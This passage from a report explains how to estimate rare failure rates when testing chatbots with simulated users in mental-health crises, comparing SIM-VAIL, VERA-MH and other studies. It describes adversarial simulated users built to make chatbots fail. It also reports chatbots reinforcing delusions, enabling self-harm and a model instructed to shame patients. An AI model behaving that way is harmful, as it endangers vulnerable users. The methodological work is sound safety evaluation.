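where m is the number of runs per profile and r is the correlation between runs of the same profile. If r is 0, the profile makes no difference and every run counts in full. If r is 1, all runs of a profile end alike and 1,000 of them are worth one. Dividing the total number of conversations by the design effect gives the number of independent conversations that would be equally informative.

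With 1,000 runs per profile and a correlation of only 0.01 between runs of the same profile, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. The 30,000 conversations therefore provide about as much information as 2,700 independent ones.

When failures are rare, even a correlation of 0.01 means that the failure rate varies greatly between profiles. Suppose that one profile in every 100 leads to a failure in 1% of its conversations, and that the other 99 never do. The average failure rate is then one in 10,000, and the correlation is almost exactly 0.01. A tester who splits 30,000 conversations among 30 randomly chosen profiles has a 74% chance of picking none of the dangerous ones, in which case every conversation passes. If each conversation used a different profile, the chance of all 30,000 passing would be 5%.

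More runs of the same 30 profiles would barely help, because the total can never be equivalent to more than 30/r independent conversations, which here is 3,000. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found this ceiling to be very low in a related setting, where language models rated the same item ten times and the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

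The effect is large in other tests of language models too:

- *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots mention by name, collected 20 answers to each prompt. The correlation was 0.258, and the 2,400 answers were worth 407.
- Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one of them the true standard error was three times as large as the usual formula suggested, equivalent to losing about eight-ninths of the questions.
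- Kim and colleagues gave small models thousands of variants of the same school arithmetic problems. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from variants that contained the fraction 2/7.

None of these studies measured the correlation for dangerous replies to people in distress, and the number of conversations needed depends heavily on it. If 30 profiles are each run 1,000 times, the 30,000 conversations are equivalent to about 15,000 independent ones at a correlation of 0.001, but only about 300 at 0.1. An operator could estimate the correlation from the stream, but only after the stream had produced a fair number of failures.

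For estimates, the standard remedy is to compute the error from differences between profiles instead of between conversations. With few profiles, this still understates the error. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, more than the 30 in this example. For clean tests, Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the rule of three is only a rough guide. It comes close in this example, where a test of 2,700 independent conversations would be clean 76% of the time and the true figure is 74%.

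Turns within a conversation are even less independent than runs of a profile. If a simulated user sends 20 messages in each of 1,000 conversations, the sample size is 1,000. Similarly, when a human red-teamer tries 100 messages and adjusts each one based on the last reply, Kaur counts them as a single trial.

Published results often don't make clear whether failures are counted by prompt or by answer. Kaur's example is Anthropic's document for Claude 2, a 2023 model, which reports four failures among 328 harmful prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and counted a prompt as one failure if one or more of its answers were bad. One of the four prompts drew a bad answer about half the time. These figures aren't enough to calculate the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

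Sending the same message many times is the only way to find a bad reply that appears once in several thousand answers to it. But to estimate a failure rate across many kinds of user, an operator who can run 30,000 conversations will nearly always learn more from new user profiles than from repeating old ones.

### Testing for many harms at once

An operator will usually want to test for encouragement of suicide, reinforcement of delusions, advice to stop medication and perhaps a dozen other harms. If each harm has its own test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one false alarm. About two in three harmless updates would therefore appear to have made the chatbot worse in some category.

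The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so that each of the 20 gets a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. It works even when the categories overlap, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. However, it lowers the power of each test. In the formula for a known baseline, 1.645 becomes 2.807, and the number of conversations needed to detect a doubling from one in 10,000 rises from about 80,000 to about 160,000. Checking the results repeatedly also increases the chance of a false alarm, and there are separate methods for correcting that.

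Correcting for multiple comparisons can greatly raise a p-value. *PresenceBench* (2026) compared two ways of running chatbots and found six safety failures in 72 cases with one and a single failure in 72 with the other. If the two were equally safe, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 12% of the time (p = 0.116). Adjusting for the other safety comparisons with Holm's method, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's, raised the p-value to 0.579. The difference may still be real, but the test was far too small to tell, and *PresenceBench* presents it as a hypothesis for later work.

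One judge can score the same transcript for all 20 categories, so testing for all of them does not require 20 times as many conversations. If 30,000 independent conversations contain no failure of any kind, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in 10,000 for the combined rate of all 20 harms. Adding up 20 separate limits would give one in 500, which is higher than necessary. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this accumulated overestimate as a known weakness of the rule. Combining categories also makes it easier to find a failure. If each of 20 harms occurs in five conversations per million and no two occur in the same conversation, 100 conversations per million contain a harm, and a sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

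The operator still needs enough conversations about each kind of crisis to learn its conditional failure rate, because a conversation with a sleepless man who believes he is a prophet is unlikely to reveal how the chatbot treats someone with an eating disorder.

Corrections for multiple tests apply to claims about rates and changes, but not to individual confirmed failures. If a reviewer reads a transcript and confirms that the chatbot encouraged a user to die, that failure happened regardless of how many other categories were tested.

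### The argument from software reliability

Engineers faced the same statistical problem when computers were first used to control critical functions in aircraft and nuclear plants. Two papers from 1993 argued that testing alone could never show that such software was safe enough.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start from a requirement in civil aviation of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. They consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. For that observer, the probability that it will run for a further t hours is

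t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so the observer should give the program an even chance of lasting as long again as it has lasted so far. To give it an even chance of lasting another billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure. Similarly, someone who knows only that a chatbot has passed 1,000 conversations should give it about an even chance of passing the next 1,000.

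Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, it will run for ten billion hours on average before it fails. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

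Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first, so later fixes improve reliability less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Each fix may also introduce a new fault. Other evidence helps only modestly. If a development method has produced ten acceptable products out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of being acceptable, which is far below the confidence needed for a requirement of one in a billion.

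#### What carries over to chatbots

The statistical argument applies to any system, but it is much less of an obstacle for a chatbot. Flight software receives ten or more inputs a second for years, so its failure rate per input must be extremely small. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, checking even their strictest requirement would take only 16 days. They set such systems aside because flight control is nothing like them. A chatbot is closer to the exception, because an operator can run thousands of simulated conversations in parallel and the failure rates of interest are thousands of times higher than those in aviation.

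Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, later rejected the idea that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They say the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. Faster computers had already raised it. They add that once testing is cheap, the main doubts are about the test equipment and the method of deciding what counts as a failure. For a chatbot, those are the simulated user and the judge.

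Some of the old difficulty returns when a chatbot is used at a large scale. An operator whose service has a billion conversations a week would need to randomly sample three billion conversations without finding a failure to show that the service fails less than once a week on average. That is three weeks of the service's entire traffic.

The formulas also depend on assumptions that were doubtful for aircraft and are even more doubtful for chatbots. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that software reliability concepts still apply to language models but that the modelling becomes much harder. The table lists the main assumptions.

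| Assumption | How well it holds for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Test inputs occur as often as they do in real use | Only as well as the simulated users match real ones. Two groups of users can have very different failure rates with the same chatbot. |
| Each test is independent of the others | Partly. A new conversation normally starts afresh, but shared profiles and memory of earlier chats create correlations. |
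| The system stays the same | Often false. A new model, system prompt or safety filter can change the rate. |
| The tester recognises every failure | Doubtful. Deciding whether a reply reinforced a delusion takes interpretation, and both human and automated judges make mistakes. |

A small departure from independence can make a run of passed tests much weaker evidence of a low failure rate. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which one failure makes another more likely on the next test. Suppose that a chatbot fails in one of every 10,000 conversations overall, but that after each failure the next conversation has a 90% chance of failing, perhaps because a faulty component stays in service for a while. Failures then come in runs of ten on average, with long gaps between runs. Under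 their formula, there is a 74% chance that 30,000 consecutive conversations would all pass, compared with 5% if the conversations were independent. Spreading the conversations over several weeks would reduce this problem.

But spreading the conversations over time makes it harder to assume that the system stays the same. In the earlier example, three million conversations took six weeks. If the developer replaces the model after three weeks, half of the evidence is about a chatbot that is no longer in use. The operator then needs some reason to believe that the new version is at least as safe before combining the two halves.

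## How are simulated users built and run?

The designer of a simulated user has to choose the situation, the person's profile, aim and writing style, how the person responds to the chatbot, when the conversation ends, and how the judge scores it. Each choice can change how often the chatbot appears to fail.

Four published projects made these choices very differently. SIM-VAIL, the mental health framework with 30 scenarios mentioned earlier, is the best documented. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026, in *Nature Medicine*) used it to test nine chatbots. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), an MIT Media Lab study, built scenarios from reported cases of harm. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*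 (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) simulated patients who used a chatbot as a therapist for alcohol problems. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the working version of the suicide-risk evaluation that the same team had proposed the year before.

| | SIM-VAIL | MIT study | Steenstra and colleagues | VERA-MH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the situations | Five vulnerabilities crossed with six aims | 18 reported cases of harm | A US survey of people with alcohol dependence | Levels of suicide risk fixed by clinicians |
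| Simulated people | 30 profiles | 2,160 scenarios | 15 personas | 100 personas |
| Does the user react to the chatbot? | Yes | No | Yes, with a changing internal state | Yes |
| Length | Up to 10 turns | About 18 turns on average | Up to four sessions of 48 turns | Up to 30 turns |
| Size | 810 conversations with 9 chatbots | 8,640 conversations with 4 models | 369 sessions under 6 conditions | 200 conversations per chatbot |

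### Choosing the situations

Weilnhammer and colleagues started with a grid that pairs five psychological vulnerabilities with six aims, and each pairing becomes a user profile. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which means a strong fear of abandonment and rejection. The user may want the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve or help with a risky action, give reassurance that makes avoidance easier, become their main emotional support, agree that their symptoms aren't serious, or admire their suffering or extreme state of mind. Using a grid means designers test combinations that might not occur to them, such as a depressed person who takes pride in despair.

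Archiwaranguprok and colleagues at MIT started from reported events instead, collecting three cases for each of six harms: addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. For each case they noted what the chatbot did and what happened to the person. GPT-5 then wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 demographic groups (four ages, two genders and three income levels), for a total of 2,160 scenarios (18 cases × 24 groups × 5 variations). One case concerned a 35-year-old man who believed that a company had killed the sentient being inside his chatbot. In one variation, the user was a teenager arguing with family about limits on screen time, and the chatbot encouraged the teenager's resentment.

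Basing the scenarios on 18 cases ties the test to failures reported outside a laboratory, although some of the cases rest on allegations in lawsuits. The test is unlikely to find kinds of failure that are absent from those cases. Each case is the core of 120 scenarios, so the 2,160 scenarios cover far fewer than 2,160 independent situations.

Steenstra and colleagues based their simulated users on an earlier epidemiological survey of 1,484 Americans with alcohol dependence, which had found five types of drinker. They placed each type at three stages of readiness to change, giving 15 personas, and ran the common types more often. The young adult type, 31.5% of the people in the survey, got 9 of every 30 runs, and the chronic severe type, 9.2%, got 3. Theirs is the only one of the four projects that weights its simulated people by how common such people are. But the weights cover only the type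 of drinker. The three stages of readiness got equal shares of the runs, and the survey didn't cover how these people write to chatbots.

For VERA-MH, clinicians made 30% of the personas high risk for suicide, 30% medium, 30% low and 10% no risk. The last group is a control, in which the judge should find no suicide risk to score. Belli and colleagues randomly and independently assigned the other traits, including age, money troubles, isolation, recent triggers and willingness to disclose. This covers many combinations with few personas, but it doesn't reproduce a real population, where isolation and high risk presumably tend to occur together.

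### Writing the profile, the aim and the style

Each SIM-VAIL profile describes a simulated user in a single paragraph. In the profile that combines psychosis with dependence, the user trusts almost nobody except the chatbot, tries to form a secret alliance with it, and suggests that family and doctors may be part of a plot. The profiles rule out requests for step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, because Weilnhammer and colleagues wanted any harm to come from the chatbot's own behaviour, not from a request it should obviously refuse.

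Unlike a patient, the model that plays the user in SIM-VAIL is also instructed to plan messages that fit the profile and are likely to make the chatbot fail. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore describe SIM-VAIL as automated adversarial red teaming. VERA-MH instead instructs its user model to portray the persona as accurately as possible, so the simulated user has no reason to keep pushing if the chatbot handles the person well.

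Language models don't write like people in distress unless instructed to. Belli and colleagues found that the simulated users in early versions of VERA-MH wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, put their states of mind between asterisks, spent a long time on pleasantries and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team added instructions to match language and tone to the persona, and the messages became shorter.

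A model that knows a persona's ethnicity may also write the persona as a stereotype. To avoid this, VERA-MH has no race category and doesn't give the model the persona's name. As a result, it can't show whether a chatbot treats people of different ethnic groups differently.

The designer also has to find a model that will play the role, because many models avoid talk of suicide. Steenstra and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro partly because they could adjust its safety filters. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all 30 SIM-VAIL profiles without a workaround.

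SIM-VAIL and VERA-MH are both open source, including their user profiles. Developers could train on these profiles as they can on a benchmark, though the test would probably stay useful longer than a benchmark because the conversations differ each time. An operator who runs simulations for months would need a supply of unpublished profiles.

### Replying turn by turn

In the MIT study, GPT-5 wrote every user message beforehand, following clinical models of how each condition gets worse, with three to five messages per stage. The system then sent the messages in order and kept the chatbot's replies in the history. Because the messages are fixed, a user in the fourth stage of a crisis sends the same words whether the chatbot has just urged them to go to hospital or cheered them on.

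Scripting gives every chatbot the same messages, so differences in the scores can't come from differences in the users. But it removes the mechanism that worries clinicians most, in which the person and the chatbot push each other further. A chatbot that says the right thing early also gets no credit for calming the user, because the scripted messages get worse whatever it says.

SIM-VAIL and VERA-MH generate each message from the profile and the conversation so far. Steenstra and colleagues also give the simulated patient an internal state made up of ten quantities, such as hopelessness, craving and belief in one's ability to abstain, each rated from 1 to 5. After every message from the chatbot, the patient model goes through five steps.

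1. It interprets the message in the light of the patient's beliefs. A patient who feels beyond help may take a suggestion to stop drinking completely as a demand designed to fail.
2. It updates the ten numbers. Hopelessness might go from 4 to 5.
3. It writes down why they changed, for example that the therapist ignored the patient's struggle.
4. It picks a way of coping, such as changing the subject, venting or intellectualising.
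5. It writes the reply that the chatbot will see.

Between sessions, a language model writes a journal of the patient's week and determines whether anything bad happened, from a relapse to a suicide. The next session starts from the patient's new state, so harm can build up over a simulated month, which can't happen in a single conversation.

It also produced failures that a short test would probably miss. One simulated patient compared depression to a flooded mine. The "Psychologist" persona on Character.AI, a platform for conversations with invented characters, spent many turns discussing how to get out of the mine, while the patient's answers grew more desperate, until the patient claimed to have no self left. Steenstra and colleagues see a real danger that a chatbot will adopt a patient's dark metaphor and treat it as fact. But one of the clinicians who reviewed the project's transcripts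 described a similar exchange as two AIs stuck in a loop. A human patient might have got bored or annoyed much sooner.

The simulated outcomes need even more caution. As a comparison, the team had some simulated patients read a US government booklet about drinking instead of talking to a chatbot. Four of those 30 runs ended in suicide within the simulated month, as many as with Character.AI and more than with any of the other chatbots posing as a genuine therapist. That 13% rate is implausible for real readers, and it mostly reflects the kind of story that a language model writes about a desperate person.

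### Deciding when to stop

A SIM-VAIL conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the user model flagged a clinically relevant failure by the chatbot. The median was eight turns. A reviewer pointed out that some people exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot, and that chatbots might recover if the conversation continued (*Peer Review File*). The team then extended 766 of the conversations that had stopped early to the full ten turns. The average concern score rose by 5.4%, so early stopping had not hidden a general recovery within ten turns. This result does not show whether chatbots would recover in much longer conversations, such as those of more than a hundred turns.

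VERA-MH allows 30 turns and lets simulated users leave early if they conclude that the chatbot has nothing more to offer. Many left early, apparently out of frustration. That is probably more realistic than endless patience, but it means an unhelpful chatbot can end up untested on the later, harder part of the conversation.

Steenstra and colleagues planned 720 sessions but completed 369, because simulated patients who quit therapy or died had no further sessions. One of the six "therapists" was a model instructed to shame and insult its patients. All of its patients dropped out after the first session, and it recorded fewer self-harm crises than the genuine chatbots, most likely because patients left before they reached a crisis. Judged by crisis counts alone, the worst therapist in the study would have looked safer than the genuine chatbots. An operator therefore needs to record how and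 when each conversation ended, and to avoid counting an abandoned crisis conversation as a pass.

### Scoring the conversation

The judges differ as much as the simulated users do. In SIM-VAIL, one model reads the whole conversation and scores it from 1 to 10 on 39 scales, 13 of which concern mental health. Another scores each exchange without the earlier ones as context, to show where a problem began. Weilnhammer and colleagues mostly report scores on a general scale of "concerning behaviour". The judge's scores for single exchanges agreed moderately with clinicians' scores.

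VERA-MH uses a flow chart instead of scales. The judge answers up to 35 questions, nearly all of them yes or no, and each answer determines the next question. The questions cover five areas: whether the chatbot noticed possible suicide risk, asked about it, guided the person to human help, stayed supportive, and was clear about the limits of an AI. In each area, questions about the most serious failures come first. A "yes" to any failure settles the rating for that area, and the chatbot gets "best practice" only if the judge finds no failures in the whole list. In the first version, the judge received the entire rubric at once, and nobody could trace its ratings to a cause. With the flow chart, Belli and colleagues can see which question a chatbot failed.

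The MIT study used the simplest scoring. GPT-5-mini labelled each reply as making the situation better, worse or neither, based on the user's latest message and a description of the scenario. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues left out the rest of the conversation so that earlier replies would not affect the label. However, the scenario description included the expected harmful outcome, such as a death, which may have led the model to label ambiguous replies more harshly.

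### What SIM-VAIL found

Each of the 30 profiles talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations. The chatbots were two versions each of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, plus Llama 3.1 70B. The newest included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, all released in 2025 and since replaced.

Users with psychosis or mania drew the most concerning behaviour from the chatbots, and those with OCD the least. The worst aims were seeking admiration for an extreme state, relying on the chatbot emotionally, and asking for permission or help with something risky. Requests for simple reassurance were the safest. The combination of condition and aim often mattered more than either alone. Users with OCD were generally low-risk, but much less so when they wanted to depend on the chatbot or get help with a risky plan. When depressed users sought admiration for their suffering, the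 chatbots became more likely to enable self-harm. Weilnhammer and colleagues also simulated psychologically healthy adults with the same six aims. These users drew significantly lower scores, so the aims alone don't explain the results.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average concern score, 1.02 on a scale that starts at 1. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the users, and another Claude model judged the conversations. When Weilnhammer and colleagues used GPT-5 for both roles instead, Claude's score rose to 1.90. They say this rules out favouritism as the explanation for Claude's lead, since 1.90 is still below GPT-5's 3.02. That claim is a little too strong, because they didn't report re-testing the other eight chatbots this way, and those scores might have risen too. The check does show that the same chatbot can score noticeably worse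 when a different model plays the user and judges the conversation.

#### How concern grew

Concern rose during the conversations, most steeply with mania and psychosis. The team sorted the conversations into four patterns: some stayed safe, some got worse gradually, some went wrong almost at once and did not recover, and some went wrong and then recovered.

In the MIT study, by contrast, replies were more likely to help at later stages of a crisis. GPT-5's share of helpful replies rose from 76% in the first stage to 93% in the fourth. The other three models did much worse in the fifth stage, which only the homicide scenarios had. The most likely explanation is that the two projects built their users differently. The MIT scripts become more explicit as the crisis deepens, which makes the danger easier to recognise. SIM-VAIL's users adapt to the chatbot and keep looking for a way past its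 defences. So whether a study finds that chatbots get worse or better over a conversation may depend as much on the simulated user as on the chatbot.

#### What one message changed

Weilnhammer and colleagues had described a loop in which the user and the chatbot make each other worse. The peer reviewer also objected that the results at that point could have come from a chatbot that escalates no matter what the user says. The team responded with two experiments on 482 conversations, each starting from the first reply that scored 7 or more for concern.

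In the first, they rewrote the user's message just before the bad reply so that it sounded calmer but still came from the same person. They then generated a new chatbot reply to each version of the message. Regenerating the reply to the original message matters because a reply selected for being unusually bad tends to look better on a second try anyway. The replies to the calmer message were far less concerning.

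The second experiment replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies over the next five turns also improved, scoring about 0.4 points lower on the ten-point scale than in the unchanged conversations, and the improvement showed no clear sign of fading. Relative to the variation in results between conversations, the effect on the very next reply was about a quarter as large as the effect in the first experiment.

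The experiments show that the chatbots responded to what the user said, and that one good reply helps a little for a while. They scored only the chatbot's messages, so there is less direct evidence for the other half of the loop, in which the chatbot makes the user worse. The first experiment matters more for anyone building simulated users, because it showed that a chatbot's failure depended heavily on the wording of a single message. The SIM-VAIL user had instructions to find wording that would make the chatbot fail.

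#### Who paid for it, and how much it covers

The senior author, Matthew Nour, works for Microsoft AI and owns Microsoft stock, and Weilnhammer is a paid consultant there. Microsoft makes Copilot, which competes with most of the chatbots in the study. Weilnhammer and colleagues disclose all of this in their competing-interests statement. Copilot was not among the nine chatbots they tested. Microsoft also funded the study in which clinicians rated the messages, while a grant from the UK's AI Security Institute paid for the simulations. None of this shows that the results are wrong, and the team has published its transcripts and code for others to check.

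SIM-VAIL is large for a study of this kind but small for finding rare failures. It tested each chatbot in 90 conversations. By the rule of three, a chatbot that passed all 90 could still have a failure rate of about 3% in conversations like these. The three repeats of each pairing also tended to score alike, with a correlation of 0.75, so the 810 conversations give about as much information on the average score as 324 independent ones (810 / (1 + 2 × 0.75), by the design-effect formula).

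### Why stable averages can hide rare failures

Steenstra and colleagues tried to show that 30 runs per therapist were enough. They adapted the idea of *saturation* from interview research, the point at which a researcher stops because new interviews add nothing new.

1. Take one measure, such as the patient's trust in the therapist, for one of the chatbots.
2. Draw runs at random from the 30, putting each one back before the next draw, to create artificial samples of every size from 1 to 30. Repeat this 1,000 times for each size.
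3. For each size, calculate the width of the 95% confidence interval.
4. Fit a curve to the shrinking widths and estimate the floor it is heading towards.
5. Call the measure saturated at the size where the width has covered 95% of the distance to that floor.

Measures reached saturation after 9.68 runs on average, and the slowest took 22.9. The team had 30 runs, so they concluded that the sample was large enough.

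For averages, this is a reasonable sign that more runs would not have changed the results much. However, the curve levels off above zero partly because of the formula the team chose to fit, since the confidence interval for an average keeps shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The method gives the wrong answer for rare events. If an event never happened in any run, its measure never varied, and the rules counted it as saturated, in some cases after one run. The rarer the failure, the sooner the method counts it as saturated. But one run without an event is compatible with a true rate of up to 95%, and even 30 such runs leave an upper limit of 9.5%. Resampling can't help, because a failure that is absent from the 30 runs will also be absent from every artificial sample made from them.

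Even a perfectly measured average would not reveal a rare failure. Suppose a chatbot scores 10 in one conversation out of every 10,000 and 1, the safest score, in all the others. Its average is 1.0009. No ordinary test could distinguish that from the average of a chatbot that never fails, so a developer who watched only the average would consider the two equally safe.

Steenstra and colleagues say their results don't prove that a chatbot is safe or free of "long-tail" risks, which they attribute to unusual scenarios outside the types of drinker they modelled. The limit also applies to the types they did model, because 30 runs would almost certainly miss a reply that the same patients would receive once in 10,000 sessions.

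### What a failure percentage from these tests means

In the MIT study, 37% of the classified replies made the user's situation worse. That figure depends on several choices unrelated to how often people come to harm, so it isn't the chance that a chatbot harms someone who turns to it.

The first choice that affects the measured failure rate is the mix of situations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used the same number of scenarios for each of the six harms. Excluding neutral replies, 55% of the replies about homicide made matters worse, compared with 23% of those about depression. By changing the proportions of scenarios, a designer could have reported almost any overall figure between those two for the same chatbots.

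The mix of models matters even more. GPT-5's replies helped in 87% of cases on average, compared with 26% for Sao10K Euryale, a model that hobbyists adapted for role-play. Euryale also produced about 41% of all harmful replies. All four models ran without a system prompt, so they lacked some safeguards that a public service might add. SIM-VAIL and VERA-MH also test models through a programming interface, which leaves out features such as crisis pop-ups and memory of earlier chats.

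The 37% figure excludes 17,246 replies to the opening messages, which contained no crisis yet. Counting those replies as harmless would lower the figure to 33%. Both figures are percentages of replies, not conversations.

A result like this is at best a conditional rate, which holds only for the scenarios the designers chose, in the proportions they chose. An adversarial design is even further from real use, because the simulated user also picks each message for its chance of causing a failure. Its result applies only to people in crisis who push the chatbot as hard and as skilfully as the simulated users do.

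An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a chatbot fails in 40% of simulated adversarial conversations about psychosis. One real conversation in 1,000 involves psychosis, and only one in 50 of those users pushes the chatbot as hard as the simulated users do. With the rest, the chatbot fails once in 1,000 conversations. The failure rate in real conversations involving psychosis is then 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.9%, and the rate across all conversations is about nine per million. Multiplying 40% by one in 1,000 would give 400 per million, which is more than 40 times too high.

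Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor" for conversations about mental health. This is fair as a claim about the kinds of failure that can occur, since 30 profiles and ten turns must miss many of the ways a real conversation can go wrong. But the results may not be a floor for how often real users meet failures. Most people who tell a chatbot about their despair are not trying to make it fail, and a test in which every user is trying to could easily overstate their risk.

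## How can tests focus on dangerous cases and still give a true rate?

A tester can fill a test with dangerous conversations and still recover the failure rate for all users by weighting the results to match how common each kind of conversation is in real use, if that is known. A developer can also sample replies from a copy of the chatbot that fails more often, then correct for the difference. Other methods measure failures where they are common and extend the trend to where they are rare. Any of these methods can cut the number of test conversations needed by a factor of ten or more, but each depends on an assumption that the test results alone can't confirm.

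### Testing each kind of conversation separately

Survey statisticians often divide a population into groups, or *strata*, and sample each one separately. For a chatbot, the overall rate is then the sum, over all strata, of

share of real conversations in the stratum × failure rate in the stratum.

Making dangerous situations more common in a test than in real use is called *enrichment*. Suppose 0.1% of conversations involve a user in crisis, and the chatbot fails badly in 1% of those and never elsewhere. The overall failure rate is then one in 100,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, a tester needs about 300 crisis simulations or about 300,000 random conversations. Collecting 25 failures, enough for a relative standard error of 20%, takes 2,500 crisis simulations instead of 2.5 million random conversations.

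A real tester doesn't know that the chatbot never fails elsewhere. Suppose the tester also runs 10,000 simulations of every other kind of conversation and finds no failures.

| | Crisis conversations | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real conversations | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Simulations | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 25 | 0 |
| Failure rate in the stratum | About 1% | Anything up to 0.03% |
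| Contribution to the overall rate | About 10 per million | Anything up to 300 per million |

By the rule of three, the second column could contribute 30 times as much as the first. The tester would need 300,000 ordinary conversations to bring the second column's upper limit down to 10 per million, and enrichment was supposed to avoid running that many.

Even a very low failure rate outside crises removes most of the benefit of focusing tests on them. If failures happen only in crises, a tester who simulates only crises can measure the overall rate with about a thousandth of the conversations that random sampling needs. If one in a million of the other conversations also fails, the best possible split between crisis and ordinary conversations still needs about a ninth as many as random sampling. That split includes roughly ten ordinary conversations for every crisis simulation, because each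 ordinary conversation in the test represents so many real ones.

For some harms, the failure rate outside the dangerous stratum is zero by definition. A chatbot can't encourage a suicidal user if the user isn't suicidal. But this holds only if the strata follow the user's real state. In practice, the operator estimates the size of the crisis stratum with a detector, which will miss people who only hint at their situation. Suppose that for every ten crises the detector counts, it misses one, and that the chatbot fails in 10% of these hidden crises because it misses the hints too. The hidden crises would then add another 10 failures per million conversations and double the overall rate.

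Errors in the shares also carry over to the estimated rate. If the formula assumes that crises make up 0.1% of conversations but they actually make up 0.2%, the true overall rate is twice the estimate, and running more crisis simulations would not reveal the error. OpenAI's figures on suicide risk show how large this uncertainty can be. They give the share of weekly users (0.15%) and of messages (0.05%), but the formula uses the share of conversations, and substituting one figure for the other changes the estimate threefold.

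When the two errors are independent, the combined error is roughly the square root of the sum of their squares. If the tester knows the conditional rate to within 20% and the share to within 50%, the overall rate is uncertain by about 54%. Knowing the conditional rate exactly would only reduce this to 50%. An outside tester, who has no access to real traffic, may do better to report the conditional rate and let the operator multiply it by the share.

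### Learning which cases to sample

Stratified testing requires someone to decide beforehand which cases are dangerous. In their "five-nines" study of arithmetic errors, discussed earlier, Kim and colleagues instead identified those cases from observed failures, using a procedure known as the *cross-entropy method*. They used nine templates for school arithmetic problems, with blanks for names, objects and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each.

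1. Draw versions of the problem at random, all equally likely, and run the model on them.
2. Find the versions that the model got wrong, and make the names and numbers in them more likely in the next round.
3. Repeat for ten rounds.
4. Mix the learned distribution with the original one, so that every version keeps some chance of selection.
5. Draw a final sample from the mixture and multiply each failure by its original probability divided by its new one.

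If the new distribution picks a version 20 times as often as the original did, a failure on that version counts as one-twentieth of a failure. A failure on a version picked less often than before counts as more than one, and the mixing in step 4 limits how much more. When 10% of draws come from the original distribution, no version can become more than ten times rarer than it was, so no failure can count as more than ten.

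Across the 17 pairings of a model and a template that Kim and colleagues tested with the same settings, this reduced the number of runs needed to match the precision of uniform sampling by a median factor of less than five. There was no saving for one pairing. In an exceptional case, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, it took 156 times fewer runs.

The large savings also depended on what counted as a failure. The model answered each problem up to 24 times, and only its most common answer counted. This removed occasional slips and left the problems the model consistently got wrong. In the case with the 156-fold saving, the model answered 16 times; with four answers, the saving was only 1.06-fold. A person in crisis receives a single reply, not the most common of several, so this method would save little if harmful replies are mostly occasional slips.

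For simulated users, the blanks could be features of the profile, such as the person's condition, aim, age and writing style. None of these studies tried this. An outside tester could do it without access to the chatbot's internals, but would need to know how often each profile occurs in real use. In the arithmetic test every version was equally likely by design, but nobody has published the share of chatbot users who are manic, sleepless and looking for permission to stop their medication.

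Kim and colleagues also adjusted each blank separately, which suits failures that depend on one value, such as a particular fraction. In SIM-VAIL, the combination of a user's condition and aim often mattered more than either alone. Adjusting each feature separately would still give a correct estimate on average, but it would save fewer runs because it could not focus tests on dangerous combinations.

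The search also needs some failures to start from, because the distribution never changes if the first rounds contain none. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes this problem in a related search over prompts, which often found no trigger for the rarest outputs and so estimated their probability as zero. An operator could easily mistake that zero for evidence of safety.

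### Sampling from a less safe copy

Sampling where failures are common and then reweighting the results is called *importance sampling*. Kim's team applied it to the inputs. A developer can also apply it to the replies to find out how often a chatbot would answer a particular message harmfully.

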